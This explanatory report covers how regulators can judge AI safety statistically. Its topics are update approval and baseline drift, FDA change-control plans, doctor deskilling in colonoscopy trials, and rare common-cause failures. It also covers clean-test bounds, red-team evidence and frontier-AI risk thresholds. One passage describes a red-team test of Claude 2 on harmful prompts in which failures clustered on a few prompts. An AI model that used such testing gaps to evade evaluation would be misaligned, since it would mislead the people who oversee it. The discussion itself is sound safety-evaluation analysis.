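Feng and colleagues simulated several ways of approving updates to an AI that sorts patients into two classes. They set a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Every version could meet the requirement to be better on one measure and within the margin on the other, yet after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last one approved, performance deteriorated consistently.

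One remedy is to keep the doctors as the baseline. If the hospital compares every version with the doctors' 0.20%, no version should have a harm rate above 0.26%, however many there have been. If it instead compares the second version with the first AI, which may itself have a rate of 0.26%, the second version could reach 0.32%.

A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it lets a developer discard improvements. If the third version reduces the harm rate to 0.10%, the fourth could return to 0.26% and still pass. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately got worse and better. Comparing them only with the original worked worst in that simulation and was barely better than approving everything.

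Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a new version with every version approved so far. They also limit the number of mistaken approvals expected over a period. Each test uses up part of this allowance, and the developer gets that part back only after enough time has passed. In the simulations, the allowance was 0.2 mistaken approvals over a window of 15 updates, or little more than a 1% risk per test. This largely prevented the decline without blocking many good updates.

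The hospital should therefore reset the baseline only when a version proves safer than the current baseline, not simply because a new version has passed.

Even these rules depend on patients and medical practice staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues had acknowledged that it is hard to say which approvals were mistakes when the ranking of versions keeps changing.

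With software, unlike with drugs, a hospital can keep the original version and run it silently on today's patients, so it doesn't have to assume that the original works as well as it used to. Running both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. The method works only if doctors can later establish what the right decision was, because the silent version's decisions are never carried out and so cause no harm that could be counted.

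### The FDA's rules for planned changes

The FDA used to approve only "locked" medical AI, and any significant change required a new review. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking permission each time. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version.

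In the 2024 version, the FDA asks for three things:

- A description of each change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The changes in a manufacturer's plan should be few and specific, and should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA will consider software that updates itself, but suggests limiting how far it may change. If an update fails its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new review. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* reports that the 2025 version of the guidance likewise explains which changes still require a new submission. A manufacturer that departs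 from its plan could face seizure of the device or a court order.

The rules also set a fixed baseline but allow it to be reset. Most American medical devices reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any planned changes. Once the FDA clears a later submission that includes those changes, manufacturers can compare new devices with the changed version.

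The baseline therefore stays fixed between clearances and can move at each one. The FDA checks the device's current performance each time, which is a safeguard, but it does not intend to re-examine whether the changes made under the plan were adequate. A long chain of clearances could therefore produce the same gradual loss as a chain of drugs each judged non-inferior to the last. If each submission also had to compare performance with the first authorised version, such a decline would be visible with little extra work.

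### When the professionals lose practice

The human baseline can also move. Suppose the hospital's doctors use the AI for most decisions, lose practice, and now cause serious harm in 0.26% of the decisions they still check themselves. An AI with a harm rate of 0.32% would be within the margin of these doctors, although it is 0.12 percentage points worse than the doctors originally were. The margin should shrink as the doctors lose practice, because their checks prevent less harm.

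Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish colonoscopy centres in the ACCEPT trial. A colonoscopy lets a doctor find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

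| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it.

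The table also shows how researchers can choose the wrong baseline without noticing. A trial that began after the centres introduced AI would have found detection 2.9 points higher with AI than without it. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than at the same centres before they introduced it. Chance could explain either difference, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials comes from doctors doing worse than they used to when they work without AI.

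The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods and much else changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection with AI was also below the earlier level, which fits these explanations at least as well as it fits lost skill. The researchers found no decrease in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were few. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, where an unusually good first period could account for part of the change.

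In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

Norwegian researchers have since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before the AI to after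 its removal.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the interval around the adjusted result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also examined different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed.

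Training may also matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results among doctors who trained with AI than among those who trained without it, but it included only six doctors.

All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A profession that hands all its decisions to AI would have far less practice, so these studies can't show how quickly its members would lose their skills.

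### After the professionals have gone

Hospitals can protect the human baseline by measuring it while professionals still work without the AI. Afterwards, they could leave a random share of decisions to professionals. If doctors kept 5% of a million decisions a year, the hospital could estimate their harm rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, and the doctors would keep some of their skill. This would take up doctors' time and, if the AI turns out to be safer, cause some avoidable harm to the patients in that 5%. Doctors who handle only one decision in 20 may be out of practice, so the hospital should compare their results with the original measurement.

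An old measurement of doctors' harm rate becomes less useful as medicine improves. If better tests would by now have let doctors cut their rate from 0.20% to 0.10%, an AI with a rate of 0.26% would still pass when compared with the old rate, despite causing more than twice as much harm as doctors would today. A hospital that still relies on doctors could supply a newer figure, as long as its patients are similar.

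Once no such hospital is left, nobody can measure D. The regulator could then turn the last reliable human rate plus the margin, 0.26% in the example, into a fixed limit and lower it whenever a safer system appears. If the regulator never lowered it, the limit would fall out of date, as the basis for aviation's one-in-a-billion figure has.

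## Rare catastrophic failures

A margin on D limits average harm, which is the same whether 100 patients are harmed one at a time or in a single afternoon. Human professionals rarely harm so many people at once, but AI could, because a fault in one program can cause the same mistake everywhere the program runs. If the fault is rare, a study of ordinary length will probably end before it appears.

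### A better average with a hidden fault

Suppose that professionals make a million decisions a year and cause 100 serious harms, scattered among unrelated cases. An AI system that replaced them would cause 50 scattered harms a year. There is also a 1% chance each year that its developer releases a faulty update, which harms 4,000 people before anyone stops it. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The AI's expected total is

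50 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 90 harms a year.

On average, the AI does less harm than the professionals. But a one-year trial with a million decisions on each side would almost never show the AI's average of 90 harms. In 99 years out of 100 there is no faulty update, and the trial would record about 50 harms by the AI and 100 by the professionals. The 95% interval would run from roughly 26 to 74 fewer harms per million decisions, so the AI would meet any margin and also pass a superiority test.

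The AI's expected advantage is only 10 harms a year, and it depends on the 1% estimate. If the chance of a faulty update were above 1.25%, the AI would be worse than the professionals. At 2%, the expected total would be 130 harms a year. A one-year trial can't be used to distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, because in nearly every such year there is no faulty update.

A trial of a million decisions provides a large sample of how the AI handles ordinary cases but a tiny sample of updates, perhaps only a dozen. Decisions made with a sound version are very weak evidence about whether the next version will be faulty.

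### The rule of three

A clean record still sets an upper limit on how common a harm can be. Let p be the chance of harm in one case. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

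p ≈ 3 / n.

Drug companies use this calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. The rule's reliability also depends on how well researchers searched for harm. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

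Suppose that doctors review all 1,250 prescription renewals in the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot in Utah and find none that would cause serious harm. The upper bound on the rate of serious harm is then 3 / 1,250, or 0.24%. At a million renewals a year, a rate that high would mean 2,400 serious harms a year.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no more, a company would need

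3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. That is the best case. If some deaths occur and the company wants to estimate the rate to within 20%, it needs about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

The small fleet makes these times look worse than they have to be. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. But 100,000 cars on public roads is a commercial launch, so the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone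 had measured it. (Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, though the calculation works only if nobody has died and the software has stayed the same.)

A bigger fleet also doesn't help estimate the risk of faulty updates. If every car receives the same update on the same night, a fleet of 100,000 cars provides only one test of that update. For the AI in the example, the relevant n is the number of years. One year without a faulty update rules out only a yearly chance above 95%. Ten such years lower the bound to 26%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 years.

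### Failure rates that testing can't reach

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft software by 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight is at most one in a billion, which is stricter than aviation's usual limit. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

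Testers can also fix each bug they find and predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because later bugs cause failures less often than earlier ones.

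Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The same odds for a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Someone who already has good reasons to trust the program can expect a longer run without failure, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and hardly any from the test.

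Littlewood and Strigini also warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They could see only one way to be confident that a repair had introduced no new fault, which was to run the program for a long time again. A company that updates its AI every month replaces each version before it has run that long.

Few professional decisions need a failure rate of one in a billion. A large but feasible study can test an AI system that makes scattered mistakes at about the same rate as a doctor. The 1993 arguments apply instead to failures in which one fault harms thousands of people and even a 1% chance per year is too high.

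### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one fault that produces many harmful errors at once because every copy of a system shares it. Professionals have such failures too. For example, a wrong dose in a national guideline could mislead thousands of doctors. But doctors read guidelines at different times, some notice when a dose looks odd, and their other mistakes are mostly independent of one another. Copies of one AI model don't vary in these ways. Even a single copy tends to give the same result when it assesses the same case again, as IDx-DR did when researchers rephotographed the same eyes.

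An obvious remedy is to have a second system check the first. If the two fail independently, the gain is enormous, because the probabilities multiply. Two AI systems that each miss 2% of dangerous prescriptions would together miss only 0.04%. If the second misses half of whatever the first misses, however, they miss 1% together, 25 times as many. (The percentages are invented.)

Independence is hard to achieve even when people work separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no habits or training, because some inputs are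 harder than others, and if one program fails on an input, another is likely to fail on it too.

AI models also fail in clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five answers to each. Only four prompts produced an answer judged worse than a plain refusal. For one of those prompts, about half of the sampled answers were judged worse, which would be very unlikely if failures were scattered at random.

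That evidence is about one model repeating itself. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but they are trained on much of the same public text and face the same hard cases. Two hospitals that buy from different vendors may also unknowingly use the same underlying model. A regulator should therefore require a developer to show that two systems fail independently before their failure rates are multiplied. This is hard to show when failures are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, so the programs would look independent, although they fail together about 1,000 times as often as independent programs would.

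### What a clean test proves

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, asks how far a clean test should change a regulator's mind. Suppose that an AI system is either unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or acceptable, with half that rate. A clean test of n cases is more likely if the system is acceptable, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The regulator starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and regards approving an unsafe system as 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one. It should approve the system only if the clean test makes "unsafe" 100 times less likely than "acceptable", so n has to be large enough to bring the ratio down to 1/100. The table compares Kaur's sample sizes with those from the rule of three:

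| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Clean cases needed, rule of three | Clean cases needed, Kaur's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Kaur's numbers are about three times as large for two reasons. Under the rule of three, an unsafe system has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, whereas Kaur's regulator wants odds of 100 to 1, which raises the numerator from 3.0 to 4.6. Kaur also compares the unsafe system with one that is half as harmful, which doubles the number of cases needed, while the rule of three doesn't specify an alternative.

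If an unsafe system harms 1 patient in 100, a regulator that began with odds of 10 to 1 in the system's favour would need only 458 clean cases. The 1,250 reviewed prescriptions would satisfy Kaur's original regulator at that harm rate, but not at 1 in 1,000.

All of these figures also assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. If 1,250 prescriptions came in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 370 independent prescriptions, and the upper bound would rise from 0.24% to about 0.8%. As for resemblance, Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions from users. Prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. (That may be deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything.)

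Kaur describes the mathematics as simple, and the harm rates are assumptions. But the analysis is useful because it shows that a better search can replace a larger sample. Suppose a team of testers would provoke a dangerous failure in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system but only 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. Three independent attempts that find nothing are then enough for the regulator who wants odds of 100 to 1. A hospital could use the same approach on updates by secretly planting faults in a few of them and counting how many its release checks catch, though this has the same blind spot as planted prescriptions.

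### Separate limits for large events

A regulator can set a separate limit for each level of severity, as aviation does, so that an AI can't pass on low average harm alone if it risks a disaster. The regulator could keep its margin on average harm and add that an event harming more than 50 people may be expected at most once in 1,000 years. The AI in the example would fail, because its faulty update is expected once in 100 years.

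Two American state laws already define catastrophic risk by its severity, although they don't specify a frequency. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

A single cut-off treats an event with 51 victims like one with 4,000. Safety engineers can avoid this with a frequency-number curve, which shows how often events harming at least N people are allowed to happen. The table gives two invented limits. An event with ten times as many victims has to be ten times as rare under the ordinary limit and 100 times as rare under the steep one.

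| People harmed in one event | Ordinary limit | Steep limit | The AI in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once a year | Once a year | Once in 100 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 4,000 or more | Once in 400 years | Once in 160,000 years | Once in 100 years |

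The AI exceeds the ordinary limit only for the largest events, but it exceeds the steep limit for events with 1,000 or more victims. Choosing the slope is a moral judgement about how much worse it is for people to be harmed together than separately. The result also depends on what the curve covers. If ten regions each buy a separate system that just meets the limit, the country will have ten times as many disasters as the curve appears to allow.

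Both methods require an estimate of how often large events happen. Showing from a track record that the rate is below once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without such an event, so in practice the developer would have to list everything that could go wrong and estimate each probability from the system's engineering. If nobody thought of a particular failure, the list would omit it and the system would still pass.

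### Counting what was known before the test

Developers usually have evidence besides testing, such as design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people know enough to justify every detail of one, and when testing has produced no failures, the details they make up can determine the answer.

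Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. In their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor might say only, "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000." The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. With n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below some required level p becomes

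θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is the rate in the assessor's statement (here one in 1,000) and θ is the confidence in it (here 80%).

A clean record adds little confidence when the formula is applied to the faulty update, with each year as one trial and 1% as the required level. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1% has 81% confidence after ten clean years. Reaching 95% would take 172 clean years, fewer than the 299 that testing alone requires but still too many to help a regulator who has to decide this year.

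The method therefore protects against exaggerating the test results, but it can't correct a bad starting judgement. If the 80% came from a developer's optimism, the conclusion will be optimistic too. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting judgement on evidence, such as how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults, though new kinds of AI have only a short record of this kind.

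Poor records can also distort the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. It finds that even a deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Some mistakes are also hard to classify. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, nobody can be sure that the braking was necessary. Utah's reviewers likewise can't be sure that blocking a renewal was necessary, because the patient never takes the drug.

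A more ambitious method is extrapolation, in which researchers measure failures common enough to observe, fit a curve, and use it to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. For a language model, they could estimate how likely each of several thousand test prompts is to cause harmful behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among the millions of prompts that users will send.

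Levy and Perl's certification test uses a bell-shaped curve in a similar way. They report that its estimates came within 1% of the exact answer for small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Researchers could check those estimates because the networks had only about 300 neurons. Even a 1% error is too large when the failure is very rare.

Extrapolation assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of common ones, and that real use resembles the test. These assumptions may be reasonable for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad medical advice and very occasionally gives terrible advice. But a regulator can't use extrapolation to estimate the risk of a faulty update, because that failure has a different cause and doesn't affect the scores of the version tested.

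### Limiting the damage

If nobody can show that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely, a regulator can still make it smaller. Suppose that the faulty update harms 400 people a week for ten weeks. The table shows how several precautions would change the result if they worked as intended:

| Arrangement | Expected harms a year | Harms from a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals only | 100 | None |
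| AI makes every decision, no precautions | 90 | 4,000 |
| AI makes only a tenth of the decisions | 99 | 400 |
| A twentieth of patients get each update first | 52 | 200 |
| AI stops after a week of unusual harm | 54 | 400 |
| The same, but reports arrive four weeks late | 70 | 2,000 |

Limiting the AI to a tenth of the decisions caps the damage but gives up most of the benefit, because the professionals still cause 90 scattered harms a year. Giving each update to a few patients first is much more attractive, because it has little downside and reduces the expected total from 90 to 52. But it assumes that the fault appears during the first ten weeks and that somebody notices. A fault that begins only on a particular date, or when a new drug comes on the market, could reach every patient before it does any harm.

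A roll-out can also grow with the evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for driverless cars in which the company claims safety only for a limited period ahead and expands the roll-out as its failure-free record gets longer. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why short claims are easier to support. After 12 months without a failure, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of a failure-free 13th month at 12/13, or 92%, but the chance of a failure-free decade at only 9%. The scheme limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, but it can't rule out a failure in the month after a large expansion.

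Stopping rules work on the same principle. The AI in the example normally causes about one serious harm a week. A hospital could decide in advance to suspend the AI after any week with five or more. Chance alone would trigger the rule about once every six years, a tolerable rate of false alarms, and a faulty update would trigger it in the first week.

A stopping rule is less effective when reports of harm arrive late. As the last row of the table shows, if reports take an extra four weeks to arrive, the update harms 2,000 people instead of 400. For missed cancers the delay could be years, which would make the rule almost useless. The rule is also useless against a fault that does all its damage in a day, and it works only if people report the harm.

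Once the AI stops, someone else has to make its decisions, which at a million a year is about 19,000 a week. If a hospital group has kept enough doctors to handle 5% of them, and those doctors can triple their pace in an emergency, about 16,000 patients a week would still have to wait. Waiting would harm some of them, so officials might hesitate to stop the AI even when they should. A larger reserve would solve this but cost much of what the AI saves, and it would work only if the reserve doctors stay in practice and other hospitals don't need them during the same failure.

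Going back to the previous version of the software is cheaper and is the natural response to a faulty update, but it doesn't help if the previous version has the same fault.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended another approach, which is to limit how much safety depends on the complex software. They cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to have a separate protective system. For prescriptions, the equivalent might be a short, fixed list of rules that blocks any dose above a safe maximum. The pharmacy would run the list and never update it at the same time as the AI. The list would be simple enough to check line by line. It would block overdoses caused by a faulty AI update, but it wouldn't catch a prescription for a drug that the patient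 should no longer be taking.

### The case against extra weight

A regulator that gives disasters extra weight will sometimes reject the option that harms fewer people. In the example, counting each victim of a faulty update twice would raise the AI's total from 90 to 130, and the regulator would keep the professionals. On average, 10 more people would then be harmed each year than with the AI.

The steep limit can do much more harm. Suppose the developer improves its checks until a faulty update has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The AI's expected total falls to 54 harms a year. It would still fail the steep limit by a factor of 160, and rejecting it would mean 46 more harms a year, or 460 over a decade. In return, patients would avoid a disaster that had about a 1% chance of happening in that decade. People harmed one at a time suffer just as much as people harmed together,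 and they are easier to ignore only because each case is too ordinary to make the news.

Defenders of giving catastrophes extra weight can point out that 4,000 injuries at once may overwhelm hospitals, and that a disaster might lead to a ban on AI systems that were saving lives. A regulator can estimate these further harms and add them to the total, which is better than using an arbitrary multiplier because other people can dispute the estimate. If the disruption after a faulty update would harm another 1,000 people, the update should count as 5,000 harms, and the AI in the original example would only break even with the professionals.

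Uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution. Nobody can verify the 1% estimate, and the developer has an interest in a low figure. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with this much uncertainty. A regulator could calculate the expected total for a range of plausible chances of a faulty update. A range of 0.1% to 5%, for example, gives 54 to 250 harms a year. When the range is that wide, it is usually sensible to demand the cheap precautions first. If they limit the harm from a faulty update to 200 people, the AI's expected total is no more than 60 a year even at 5%, and the disagreement about extra weight hardly matters.

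### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar choice when they decide which dangers would make a model unacceptable. Anterola and colleagues propose basing the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

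They do this once with the AI and once without it, and the difference is the harm the AI adds. A further multiplier reflects how widely the company releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

The new method makes different companies' thresholds comparable, which they currently aren't. When Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' published policies on cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's policy referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's described what a model can do, such as attacking well-defended targets by itself. The numbers for the new method are much less settled. The baseline for cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, but plausible values range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other inputs are illustrations. For biological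 weapons, there was too little evidence to support any number.

When harm is measured by its expected value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people counts the same as the certain death of 1,000. A threshold based on expected harm alone therefore gives disasters no extra weight, and its result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

Many companies already use marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baselines have included human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A company that can choose its baseline can make almost any model's added risk look small. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk of the one before, every release looks minor, but the total risk rises by 63%. This is the same problem as biocreep, except that drug regulators check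 the comparator. A company that compared all ten releases with the risk before the first one would have to report the full increase.
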